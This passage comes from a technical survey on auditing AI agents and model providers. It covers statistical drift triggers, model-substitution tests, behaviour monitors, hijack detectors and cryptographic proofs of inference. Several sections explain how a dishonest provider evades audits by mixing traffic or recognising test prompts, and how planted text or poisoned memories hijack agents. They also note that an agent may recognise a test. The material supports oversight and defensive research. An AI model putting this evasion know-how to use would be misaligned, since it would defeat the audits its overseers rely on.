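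Suppose a provider promises that at most 2% of an agent's runs will violate its policy, and an auditor suspects the rate is now 6%. A predicate marks each run as a violation or clean. A violation is three times as likely at 6% as at 2%, so it multiplies the score by 3. A clean run multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.959. The trigger fires when the score reaches 100, which makes α 1%.

If the true rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 0.06 + 0.94 = 1. At any lower rate it is less than 1. So if the provider keeps its promise, the trigger has at most a 1% chance of ever firing.

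To see how quickly it detects drift, take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A violation adds ln 3 ≈ 1.0986 and a clean run subtracts about 0.0417, so about 26 clean runs cancel one violation. At a true rate of 6%, the average gain per run is

0.06 × 1.0986 − 0.94 × 0.0417 ≈ 0.0267.

The log of the score has to rise by ln 100 ≈ 4.605, so the trigger takes about 4.605 / 0.0267 ≈ 172 runs on average. This estimate ignores overshoot. The last violation usually carries the score past 100, so the true average is higher, by at most about 41 runs.

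The most important assumption is that the runs are independent, although it is enough that each run has at most a 2% chance of a violation whatever happened before it. If violations come in bursts of five, because five runs in a row read the same poisoned document, each burst multiplies the score by 3⁵ = 243. Even if the long-run rate is 2%, the chance that a burst sets off the trigger within the first 26 runs is then more than 8%. To reduce this dependence, the auditor could count each document or customer once, or space the runs out. Sticky routing, as in Claude's 2025 faults, can create the same dependence.

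The parties must also fix the multipliers, the threshold and the predicate beforehand, and count every run, since a party that can choose which runs to count can produce either verdict. The predicate's false alarms count as violations too. At the 6.7% false-alarm rate of Hua and colleagues' predicates, this trigger would fire on a perfectly behaved agent after about 130 runs, so the promise must be about the rate of all flagged runs, including false alarms. The mix of tasks should also stay stable, or the trigger may fire because customers have started asking for harder things.

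The trigger detects a change more slowly after a long good record. At a 2% rate, the log score falls by about 0.019 per run, so after 1,000 runs a rise to 6% would take nearly 900 more runs to detect. Restarting the score at 1 every quarter would limit this delay, but each restart brings a new 1% chance of a false alarm, or up to about 4% a year.

Richter and colleagues apply the same principle to graded behaviour, such as how toxic an answer is on a scale from 0 to 1. For each prompt, a scoring program grades the baseline model's answer (b) and the current model's answer (b′), and the stake is multiplied by

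(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

Here φ is a small neural network, trained only on earlier rounds, that learns where the two models' scores differ. The tolerance ε is the amount of change the parties agree to ignore. One way to set it is to measure how far the scores move when only the sampling settings change.

With no tolerance for change (ε = 0) and a significance level (α) of 5%, the test detected almost 80% of even the mildest deliberately corrupted models within 2,000 samples, and false alarms stayed below 5%. With some tolerance, it detected the difference in translation skill between two models in nearly every trial after 100 samples. The test needs a reliable scoring program, which does not exist for behaviours such as deception. It can also miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a rare prompt sets off. In a contract, its advantage over model equality testing is that the parties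 choose which behaviour matters and how much change is acceptable.

### Providers that evade the tests

All these tests assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. Cai and colleagues describe several ways for a dishonest provider to avoid detection. The simplest is to return less information. Providers can turn off log probabilities, or block requests for very short outputs. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The reason is unknown, but the change made one-token checks more expensive on OpenRouter.

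A provider can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from quantised versions. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised version, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. For smaller models, the test rarely detected the substitution even when every answer came from the quantised version, a much worse result than the median Gao and colleagues reported.

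If a provider sends only a share π of its traffic to a substitute model, every difference in token frequency is multiplied by π, and the MMD, a sum of squared differences, is multiplied by π². At 20%, the MMD is 4% of its full size, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution. An audit costs under a dollar, so the larger sample is often affordable. The provider also gives up four-fifths of the savings it would get from substituting all its traffic.

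Mixing also slows the trigger in the worked example. If the honest model violates the policy in 2% of runs and the substitute in 6%, an even mixture violates it in 4%, and the trigger takes about 1,170 runs to fire. If only a quarter of the runs use the substitute, the rate is 3% and the score shrinks on average, so the trigger will probably never fire. The auditor can fix this by putting half of the starting stake on 6% and half on 3%, then adding the two scores. The combined score will detect a steady 3% rate after roughly 2,400 runs, and it delays detection at 6% by at most about 26 runs.

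A provider undermines a test most by recognising its questions. It can compare incoming prompts with known benchmarks, then answer the matches with the advertised model and everything else with the cheaper one. The letter "x" with a one-token limit is easy to spot, and so are five published prompts sent 50 times each. Miao and colleagues designed their test to work even if the provider recognises some of the prompts. It converts each prompt's p-value pⱼ to tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], where π is now the usual constant, and averages the results, so one very small p-value dominates. If the provider recognises four of the five prompts, and these give p-values of about 0.5 while the fifth gives 0.0001, the combined p-value is about 0.0005, which is still a clear rejection. If the provider recognises all five, the advertised model answers every prompt and the test cannot detect the substitution.

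An auditor can make a test harder for the provider to recognise by keeping the prompts secret, varying them and sending them from ordinary accounts. Publishing a hash commitment to the list beforehand lets the auditor show later that they did not pick the prompts after seeing the results. But the auditor must reveal the prompts to prove the result to an outsider, and cannot safely reuse them afterwards. New prompts need a new baseline. The auditor can compute one privately for an open-weight model, but for a proprietary model they must send the prompts to the provider before any change occurs. Most of these tests also depend on repetition, which can reveal the audit to the provider.

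The other reply is to test with real traffic. Gao and colleagues intended their test for users' own tasks, and a provider that answers a customer's real prompts with the good model is giving that customer what they paid for. But reference answers are again hard to get. Real prompts seldom repeat, so someone must also run each one on a trusted copy of the model, and many contain private data. For a proprietary model, the only trusted copy may belong to the provider under test. If the test samples only a few customers, a provider that can work out who is checking can also still cheat the others.

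A test on violation rates needs no reference copy because every real run counts towards the score. This protects the test from a provider that looks for test prompts, but not from a customer who provokes violations. An agent may also recognise a test without its provider's help.

Little evidence exists on how well secret or real-traffic prompts work against a provider that is actively looking for them. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software method lets users reliably detect model substitution by a determined provider. Stronger evidence requires the provider's cooperation, through hardware attestation or records that let someone else recompute the answers.

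## Monitors that compare an agent's actions with its past

A company that runs an agent can see its answers, settings and tool calls, the approvals staff gave, and often the model's written reasoning. Monitoring software can compare any of these records with those from an earlier period and raise an alarm when they differ. What an alarm proves depends on which of these records the software compares.

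### Configurations and approvals

KYA, Quadri's governance software, compares the fingerprint of an agent's current definition with that of the definition the company approved. The fingerprint leaves out counters, timestamps and deployment details, because these change all the time. In a 28-day illustration, the fingerprint first changes on day 18, when someone edits the system prompt without review. The software alerts the operator and identifies the field that changed.

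Comparing the fingerprint of an agent's current definition with that of the approved one almost always shows correctly whether the definition has changed. However, the comparison doesn't distinguish a corrected typo from a deleted safeguard, and it misses any change outside the definition. A company can sign the approved definition's fingerprint so that an auditor can check it later, but the signature doesn't show that the running agent uses that definition.

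For each run, KYA also records the level of human oversight in the agent's settings and the level that actually applied. Quadri gives the example of an agent set to a "hybrid" mode that runs autonomously 90% of the time. The fingerprint would stay the same, because nobody edited the setting. Quadri regards this as a gap under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

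The gap would suit a contract because an auditor can find it by counting. A provider might promise, for example, that staff will approve every payment above $1,000. But the provider's own software records whether a person was involved, so the provider could fake an approval. Approvals signed with each reviewer's own key would be harder to fake, though they wouldn't show that the reviewer had read the request.

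### Tool use under the same goal

An agent that switches from market research to booking travel will naturally use different tools. *MI9*, whose authors worked in model risk management at Barclays, therefore keeps a separate baseline for each goal. It compares how often events such as tool calls occurred in the past and occur now, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2.

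Here pᵢ is the past share of event i and qᵢ is its recent share. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no events in common.

Suppose 70% of an assistant's calls used to be searches, 20% drafts and 10% sent emails, and the shares are now 50%, 20% and 30%. The divergence is about 0.05. How unusual that is depends on the number of calls. With 100 independent calls in each period, chance alone would produce a value this large about one time in a thousand, compared with about one time in four if there were only 20. For quantities such as response time, *MI9* uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks old and new values together and checks whether the new ones cluster towards one end.

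The goal label is a weak point, because an agent that declares a new goal could escape comparison with its old behaviour. The framework accepts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour fits the declared goal, but two verifiers could disagree about whether it does. Its alarm thresholds also adapt to past variation, so they may miss slow drift. If a trading agent raises its position sizes by 1% a week, they are 68% larger after a year, but a monitor that compares each week with the one before would never measure a change of more than 1%. A fixed baseline would reveal the increase, but it would also flag every legitimate change since the baseline date.

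*MI9* reports that its whole framework detected 99.81% of violations across 1,033 scenarios, but gives no separate results for the drift detector. Gemini models generated the scenarios and logs and judged the results, so this is weak evidence about real agents. The paper also reports a false positive rate of 0.0121%, which it defines as the share of detections that were wrong. That figure is of little use for estimating how often the monitor would flag a clean session, because the generator built violations into the scenarios.

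A sensible measure of drift can still produce many false alarms if its threshold comes from the wrong comparison. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a monitor that converts an agent's written reasoning into vectors (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and measures how far these have moved from the vectors of approved baseline runs. A common way to set the threshold is to split the baseline in half and compare the halves. In their simulation of 17 agents, a threshold set this way flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents whose behaviour had not changed.

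Narayanan and Nagaraj attribute these false alarms to sample size. Their framework requires at least 500 baseline samples for the highest-risk agents, so each half of the baseline contains at least 250. Comparing a live batch of 25 runs with the full baseline would more than double the sampling noise, and ordinary batches would exceed the threshold. When they instead set the threshold using sample sizes that matched the live comparison, the false alarms disappeared, and the monitor still flagged every simulated agent that had drifted.

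### Scores computed on the user's prompts

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a plugin for coding agents such as Claude Code that scores the user's prompts instead of the agent's actions. The score comes from comparing each prompt with short texts called anchors. Positive anchors describe good practice, such as checking the live website after an update. Negative anchors describe mistakes that the user has complained about, such as putting a secret key in the code because the project is small. The plugin computes

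drift(q) = score⁺(q) − score⁻(q),

where score⁺ is the prompt's weighted average similarity to its three closest positive anchors and score⁻ is the same for negative anchors. A low value is a bad sign. The plugin raises an alert if the score falls below −0.032 or if the prompt's similarity to any one negative anchor reaches 0.538. It then adds the matching anchors to the text that the model reads.

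The AUC was 0.83 on prompts that came from real Claude Code sessions and were labelled by a language model. It was 0.92 on 100 synthetic prompts, but Wang also used those prompts to set the thresholds. Rewriting the anchors from general maxims into first-person descriptions of tasks raised the AUC on the synthetic prompts from 0.51, about the same as guessing, to 0.79.

The plugin computes the score before the agent responds, so a request to tidy up a database gets the same score whether the agent removes duplicates or deletes everything. An alert can show that a request resembles ones that have gone badly before, which may be useful, but it isn't evidence that the agent has drifted. A user could trigger one just by wording a prompt badly.

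Alerts also change the agent they are supposed to monitor. In a trial with six models, adding alerts made the models significantly better at resisting fabrication but had no significant effect on the other three measures. The models became slightly worse at refusing destructive requests, though this may be due to chance. Wang suspects they became worse because the alert described the bad behaviour to them.

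### A trading policy's response to cost

In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) propose monitoring how strongly a trading agent's decisions respond to costs. Their statistic is based on regret, the average loss from having to decide before the actual costs are known. They report that regret equals the covariance between costs and decisions (how far the two move together), integrated along a path from certainty to the uncertainty the firm actually faced. The ordinary covariance, which a firm can calculate from its logs, is never less than the regret, and is exactly twice the regret when decisions are a straight-line function of costs.

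A small example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a policy buys 100 fewer shares for each extra cent of cost per share, and costs have a standard deviation of 2 cents. If the cost is d cents above average, a trader who assumed the average has bought 100d shares too many. The loss per share rises from close to zero on the first of these shares to d cents on the last, so the total is 100d × d/2 = 50d² cents. The average of d² is 4, so the average regret is 200 cents. The covariance, ignoring its sign, is 100 × 4 = 400, twice the regret.

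If retraining halves the policy's response to 50 shares per one-cent change in cost, the covariance falls to 200. The covariance also falls to 200 if the policy stays the same but the variance of costs halves. A drift trigger should therefore divide the covariance by the variance of costs, which gives the response per one-cent change, or replay the policy on a fixed set of costs. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that replay doesn't require access to the model's weights and lets a firm calculate the regret exactly. They demonstrate the monitor only on synthetic data, so its false alarm rate in a real market is unknown.

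### Why most alarms can be false

The most careful test of monitors that read execution traces concerns hijacking, in which an attacker plants text that redirects an agent. A hijack is a single event and isn't necessarily drift, but hijack detectors read the same tool calls a drift monitor would. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven earlier evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. In a working company, successful hijacks are probably much rarer.

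This matters because the share of alarms that are true, called precision, depends on how common hijacks are:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Here π is the share of sessions that attackers hijack, TPR is the share of hijacks that the detector catches, and FPR is the share of clean sessions that it wrongly flags.

Suppose attackers hijack 10 of a company's 10,000 sessions, and a detector catches 90% of hijacked sessions and flags 1% of clean ones. It catches 9 hijacks and flags about 100 clean sessions, so about 92% of its alarms are false. If half the sessions were hijacked, as in some test sets, about 99% of its alarms would be true. For half the alarms to be true at the company's hijack rate, the detector could flag at most about 0.09% of clean sessions.

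If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would also flag about 8 of the 9 hijacks and only 1 of the 100 false alarms. But two detectors that read the same trace will often flag the same harmless but unusual sessions, so the real reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

Abbasi and colleagues measured the problem on two datasets. The first, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic runs in five fields, including banking and email. The second consists of recorded runs of five commercial models from AgentDojo, 2,294 of them hijacked and 392 clean. They trained several detectors, some using only tool names and features such as run length, and others using the full text. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request.

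A detector that combined tool counts with behavioural features had an AUC of 0.879 on AgentDrift. The researchers set its threshold to catch 80% of the hijacks in the training data. At a hijack rate of 2%, only 7.6% of its alarms would be true, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. If it also caught 80% of hijacks in the test data, it must have flagged about 20% of clean sessions. This precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the clean sessions were designed to look suspicious.

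When more than about half of the tool calls in the test involved tools that the detectors hadn't seen in training, the detectors' performance ranking reversed. One detector represented every unknown tool with the same input, which it hadn't been trained to interpret. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed this. A company that gives its agent a new set of tools should therefore retest its monitor.

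None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, where their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52. One of the same designs reached an AUC of 0.996 when the researchers both trained and tested it on AgentDojo. Abbasi and colleagues found that superficial features, such as fixed attack phrases, were enough to separate hijacked runs from clean ones within each dataset, so a high score on one dataset may not mean that a detector can recognise hijacking in general.

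AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either dataset, reached 0.930 on AgentDojo. But if 2% of runs were hijacked, only 9.6% of its alarms would be correct when it used an open-weight model and its published decision rule. GPT-4o produced 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs, so these results may not hold for other agents. The attackers also did not try to evade the detectors.

A monitor that is unreliable about single sessions can still detect drift. In the example with 10,000 sessions, the company expects about 109 alarms. If the hijack rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, it should get about 189, which is almost eight standard deviations more. The company could use an e-process to make this comparison continuously. But the count would also reach 189 if the hijack rate stayed at 0.1% and the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.8%. Someone has to examine a sample of the flagged sessions to find out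 which rate rose.

### What a record cannot settle

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that some drift is undetectable by any monitor that reads only the system's own record. They define drift as a departure from the goal that a responsible person or institution has set. If two possible runs leave identical records but only one is free of drift, the monitor gives both the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. Adding monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record.

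Making the monitor random doesn't help either. If it reports drift with probability p when it reads this record, it is wrong with probability p about the clean run and 1 − p about the drifted run. It is therefore wrong at least half the time about at least one of the two runs.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bibliography entry, which can look complete and correct even if the cited work does not exist. Only a search of the literature can show whether it does.

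The proof is simple, so the argument depends on its assumption that such pairs of runs exist. These pairs are easy to construct when a goal concerns something outside the record. Suppose an email assistant must write only to Alice, and her employer gives her old address to someone else. A message to that address produces the same record before and after the change, but reaches Alice only if sent before it. This differs from the problem of unlogged messages, which Zhao and colleagues analysed, because here the log can be complete and accurate.

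The result doesn't show how common such pairs are. Li and colleagues require a monitor to be right about every possible run, but an insurer could accept one that is wrong about one run in a thousand. The insurer would still need information from outside the record to estimate the error rate, which it could get, for example, by asking a sample of recipients who they are.

The argument does not apply when the parties define drift by the record itself. Whether more than 1% of logged messages went to unlisted addresses depends only on the log, so the answer must be the same for two identical logs. The same is true of a changed fingerprint, a fall in recorded approvals or a shift in the frequency of tool calls. Defining drift this way increases basis risk, because each of these can change without harm to anyone, and harm can occur while all of them stay the same.

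For other kinds of drift, the monitor needs outside information, such as a mail gateway's log or a customer's confirmation. Replaying a run can also provide some of this information. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that reported a successful booking but had leaked a user's credentials, because one of its stored memories contained an attacker's payment address. The memory looked routine, and only a replay with its harmful content removed showed that it had caused the leak. Running a separate replay for each memory is too slow for live use, so Pan and colleagues train a model on past replays to estimate the results.

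Li and colleagues also calculate how often outside checks are needed. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then L steps are all correct with probability at least pᴸ. With p = 0.95, this bound is 51% after 13 steps and 49% after 14, so a designer who wants at least even odds that every step between checks is correct should check every 13 steps. Keeping the probability at 90% or more would require a check every two steps.

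### Penalties and reviews

A signal should carry a penalty only if it is reproducible, like the conditions that determine insurance payouts, and if the party that would pay the penalty does not control the data behind the signal. Unapproved configuration changes and shortfalls in human approvals come closest to this standard among the signals that compare an agent with its past.

A contract should penalise only unapproved changes, so that it doesn't punish routine maintenance. It could require a named reviewer to sign the new fingerprint before the change takes effect. KYA stores both the stated time of a change and the time the database recorded it, which makes backdating easier to spot. The auditor would still need evidence that the agent was running the signed definition. Even then, the trigger would prove only that the provider broke a procedure, not that the agent behaved worse, so a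 modest fixed penalty would be more appropriate than compensation for harm.

A change in the agent's response to cost could also trigger a penalty if the firm and its auditor agreed in advance on a fixed set of test costs and a permitted change, then replayed the policy on those costs. The ordinary covariance from live trading can only prompt a review, because the market also affects it.

The parties could make the comparison of tool use just as reproducible by freezing the baseline, the goal labels and the threshold. It should still lead only to a review, because a customer can change an agent's tool use by giving it different work. Hijack detectors and comparisons of written reasoning should also lead only to a review, since their error rates can vary greatly with the task, the tools or the method of setting the threshold. The prompt score is weaker still, because it doesn't measure the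 agent's behaviour.

A review can start with a temporary restriction. *MI9* gives the example of limiting a trading agent's position sizes until a person reviews the alarm. In the example with 109 alarms and 9 real hijacks, a precaution that costs $10 per alarm is worthwhile if catching a hijack saves more than about $121. If each alarm led to a $10,000 penalty, about 11 out of 12 penalties would fall on clean sessions.

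## Proving which model produced an output

A contract can specify which model an agent must use. If the provider runs a different model, the change may not show up in the agent's tool calls, and tests of the model's answers fail if the provider recognises the auditor. A provider that cooperates can give stronger evidence. It can record small fingerprints of a run so that a verifier with the same weights can repeat part of the computation and compare, or it can produce a cryptographic proof that anyone can check without the weights. Trusted hardware adds less overhead than such a proof, but users have to trust the chip maker.

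Honest providers also have reasons to want this evidence. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that developers can use it to detect tampering by insiders. Quality also varies between companies that host the same model. *DiFR* cites an evaluation of vendors serving Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, in which some vendors' tool calling was only 61–72% similar to a reference version's.

### Why two honest runs differ

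Even if the provider is honest, running the model again on the same input often produces a different text, so comparing the two texts is an unreliable check. This can happen because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits but have the same problem, and the order in which they add depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once.

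When two tokens are almost equally likely, these tiny differences can change which one the model outputs, and one different token can change the rest of the reply. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness and produced 80 different replies. Special software can remove much of this variation as long as the hardware stays the same, and then an exact comparison works. Providers that use several kinds of chip need a check that tolerates harmless differences.

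A verifier can process a reply faster than a model can generate it, often with three to five times the throughput, because it can run the model on the finished text all at once instead of generating the reply one token at a time.

### Fingerprints of activations

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute on the way to each token. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of them per token. Rounding can change the small ones drastically, but the large ones come out nearly the same on different chips. The method therefore uses only the largest:

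1. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer and notes their positions.
2. It computes a polynomial that passes through these 128 points, using whole-number arithmetic, and stores the coefficients. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 768 for a plain list of positions and values.
3. The verifier runs the same weights over the prompt and the reply, finds its own 128 largest activations, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions to recover the provider's values.
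4. The verifier compares the two sets. A computer stores each value as a power of two (the exponent) and some significant digits (the mantissa). The reply fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, where the exponents match, the mantissas differ by more than 10 units on average or by a median of more than 8.

The researchers tested three models on two types of GPU (the chips that usually run AI models) and with different implementations of the models' attention step. At most 28 exponents differed when the provider was honest, and at least 125 differed when it used a different model. When the researchers added hidden instructions to the provider's prompt, at least 67 exponents differed. The shortest of these instructions told the model to praise tacos. Making the fingerprint takes 0.26 milliseconds per token.

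Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes, but they chose the thresholds after looking at the same error statistics. Each hardware test used 400 prompts per model, or 1,200 replies in all. Even on fresh data, 1,200 replies without a false alarm would rule out only false-alarm rates above about 0.25%. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic was also small, and Ong and colleagues expect minor prompt edits and light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

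A dishonest provider can also generate the reply with a cheaper model, run the promised model over the finished text once, and record the fingerprints from that run. The fingerprints will match because they show only that the promised model produces these activations when it processes the text, not that it generated the text.

A separate check on how the provider chose the tokens can address this. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model on computers it did not control and combined TOPLOC with such a check. Its verifiers could audit a batch up to 100 times faster than a provider could generate it. The verifiers could audit a random sample instead of every batch, since providers did not know which batches would be checked. If cheating saves $1 per batch and the verifiers audit 5% of batches, a penalty above $20 makes cheating unprofitable, as long as audits catch it.

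### Checking tokens with a shared seed

*DiFR* proposes Token-DiFR, a way to check the choice of tokens. A model gives every possible token a score. The serving software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the random sequence, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce the noise.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 3.30 for "Tuesday", 3.29 for "Thursday" and 1.30 for "Friday", so the verifier would choose "Tuesday". If the provider's reply contains "Thursday" instead, the gap is 0.01, which a rounding difference could easily cause. If it contains "Friday", the gap is 2.00, which suggests a different model, seed or setting. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs.

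More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs, but more than 95% often matched even when the provider had made a minor change. The test may therefore need thousands of tokens to detect such a change.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations instead. The provider and the verifier each multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few, and measure the distance between the results. The table shows roughly how many tokens reliable detection takes at a 1% false alarm rate.

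| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | 300 | 2 to 4 |
| 8-bit storage of earlier results (the KV cache) | 1,000 to 5,000 | 4, or up to 20 on the noisiest model |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 | Cannot detect |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand, or no detection on the noisiest model with mixed chips | Cannot detect |

Token-DiFR only requires the provider to share the seed and the details of how it picks tokens. Activation-DiFR needs no shared seed, but a provider can still write the text with a model that uses less compute and then fingerprint it with the correct model. *DiFR* argues that this saves no compute, because the provider has to run the correct model anyway. However, processing a finished text takes less compute than generating it, so a provider could still save compute if the substitute model uses very little.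 Using both methods prevents this.

The choice of "honest" runs also affects the result. On the noisiest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a run using Hugging Face's software differed from the reference about as much as a run with an 8-bit cache did. The researchers left the Hugging Face run out of the main baseline, noting that users must decide which differences they accept. A contract should therefore list the permitted chips and software before any test.

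This kind of check might have caught the compiler bug that affected Claude in August 2025, if Anthropic had compared its live servers with a correct implementation. *DiFR* simulated a similar fault, in which the software picked at random from the top two or top 32 tokens 1% of the time, ignoring their scores. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed chips, the standard average missed the two-token version, but a score that gave more weight to rare large gaps detected it. If a fault affects only a few requests, as Claude's routing error did at first, a provider would do better to check individual replies with activation fingerprints than to average over all traffic.

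Both methods need the weights. For a closed model, that limits them to the provider and any auditor the provider admits.

### Checking a computation without repeating it

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying a matrix of weights W by a list of numbers x. There is a standard way to check the result, y, without repeating the multiplication. Before the run, the client picks a secret list of random numbers r and computes rW. When the server returns y, the client checks that

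r · y = (rW) · x.

If y is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 10,000 multiplications instead of 25 million.

*Maverick* (2026) describes a scheme in which a client delegates matrix products to a server and checks the results. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the client stores only 3.3 GB, and the server does no work beyond the inference itself. But if the check depends on a secret, anyone who knows the secret can invent a false result that passes, so the client's record of the check would not convince anyone else, such as an insurer.

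A proof for outsiders uses random numbers that nobody can choose, as in the system that *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes. These proofs work with whole numbers, so the provider has to run an integer version of the model in which every rounding step has exactly one correct result. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which anyone can recompute if the weights are public. After running the model, it also commits to the intermediate values. Each step of the computation becomes an equation, called a constraint, that these values must satisfy.

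To prove that 1,000 divided by 256 rounds to 4, for example, the provider adds half of 256 to 1,000 and shows that

1,128 = 256 × 4 + 104, with 0 ≤ 104 < 256.

Without the limit on the remainder, the provider could claim that the answer was 3 and the remainder 360. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the provider shows that the input and output appear together in a published table.

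Sable calculates with remainders after division by a prime of about two billion, because this is fast. This gives a prover another way to cheat, since different numbers can have the same remainder. For example, 9 and 2 have the same remainder when divided by 7, so a prover could pass off 2 as the product of 3 and 3. Sable prevents this by limiting the size of every value so that two different results can never have the same remainder.

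Checking every constraint separately would take too long, since a run of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters has about 600 billion committed values. Instead, the proof multiplies the error in each constraint by a random number and adds up the results. The sum is zero if every constraint holds, and almost certainly not zero if even one fails. A procedure called sumcheck reduces the claim about this sum to claims about the committed data at a few random points, which the verifier can check against the commitments. The random numbers come from hashing the commitments, so the provider cannot change its values after seeing them. Solberg puts the soundness error, roughly the chance that one attempt at cheating succeeds, at 2⁻¹⁰³.

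### What proofs cost

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM produced proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *DiFR* says that proving one pass through the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 803 seconds, but Ong and colleagues give that figure as the time to check the proof. The first is more plausible, because *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove and 2.36 seconds to check on the 7-billion-parameter version. Ong and colleagues also estimated that a 2,000-token reply would take weeks, but they assumed a separate proof for each token, whereas Sable proves a whole reply in one pass over the finished text.

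*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved GPT-2's inference in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve was tested on the much larger Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

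| System | Model | Tokens in one proof | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Proving compared with inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion | Not stated | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s | Not stated |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 | About 9 s in batches of 24, or 58.8 s alone | 18.8 MB | 17 to 21 s | 72 to 94 times |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | 41 to 50 times |

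Proof times have fallen quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama 4 model. Solberg estimates that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM.

The last column compares Sable with its own software running the integer model, but FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used serving program, processing prompts. Processing a prompt takes less computing time per token than writing a reply, so FlashProve's multiple would probably be lower for long replies. A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents in rented computing time, while a provider charging $3 per million tokens would earn about 1.2 cents for them. Proving every reply would be expensive, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random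 1% of replies after the provider has sent them.

FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second counts every token in each 1,024-token window, and most of those may belong to the prompt. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that the main benchmark checked only one generated token per request. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply at about the same speed, but this check is looser than requiring an exact match with the model's top-ranked token. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and Solberg notes that it would accept a reply that the provider had cut short. A Sable proof covers every token, the sampling and the rule for when to stop.

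Exact proofs also require the provider to serve the integer model. The top choice of FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit version's at 6.8% of positions in one test text and 9.4% in another. If 6.8% of tokens differ independently, a 100-token reply has less than a 0.1% chance of matching throughout. This is consistent with Ticong, which reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the 16-bit model on 86.3% of tokens. Its integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the 16-bit versions on two standard benchmarks, so different tokens don't necessarily mean much worse answers.

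FlashProve's proofs hide the model's weights, but each Sable proof reveals a little about them, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct a closed model. Sable is therefore suitable for models whose weights are already public. Neither system can yet handle very long agent sessions. Sable's longest test was 16,384 tokens, and FlashProve's limit is 1,024.

### Proofs about a private trace

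A provider can use the same techniques to prove that an agent kept to its policy without showing anyone the trace. At the end of a session, the provider publishes the last value of the trace's hash chain. It then proves that it knows a trace that produces this hash and satisfies the agreed predicate. The verifier sees the hash, the predicate and the proof, but none of the emails.

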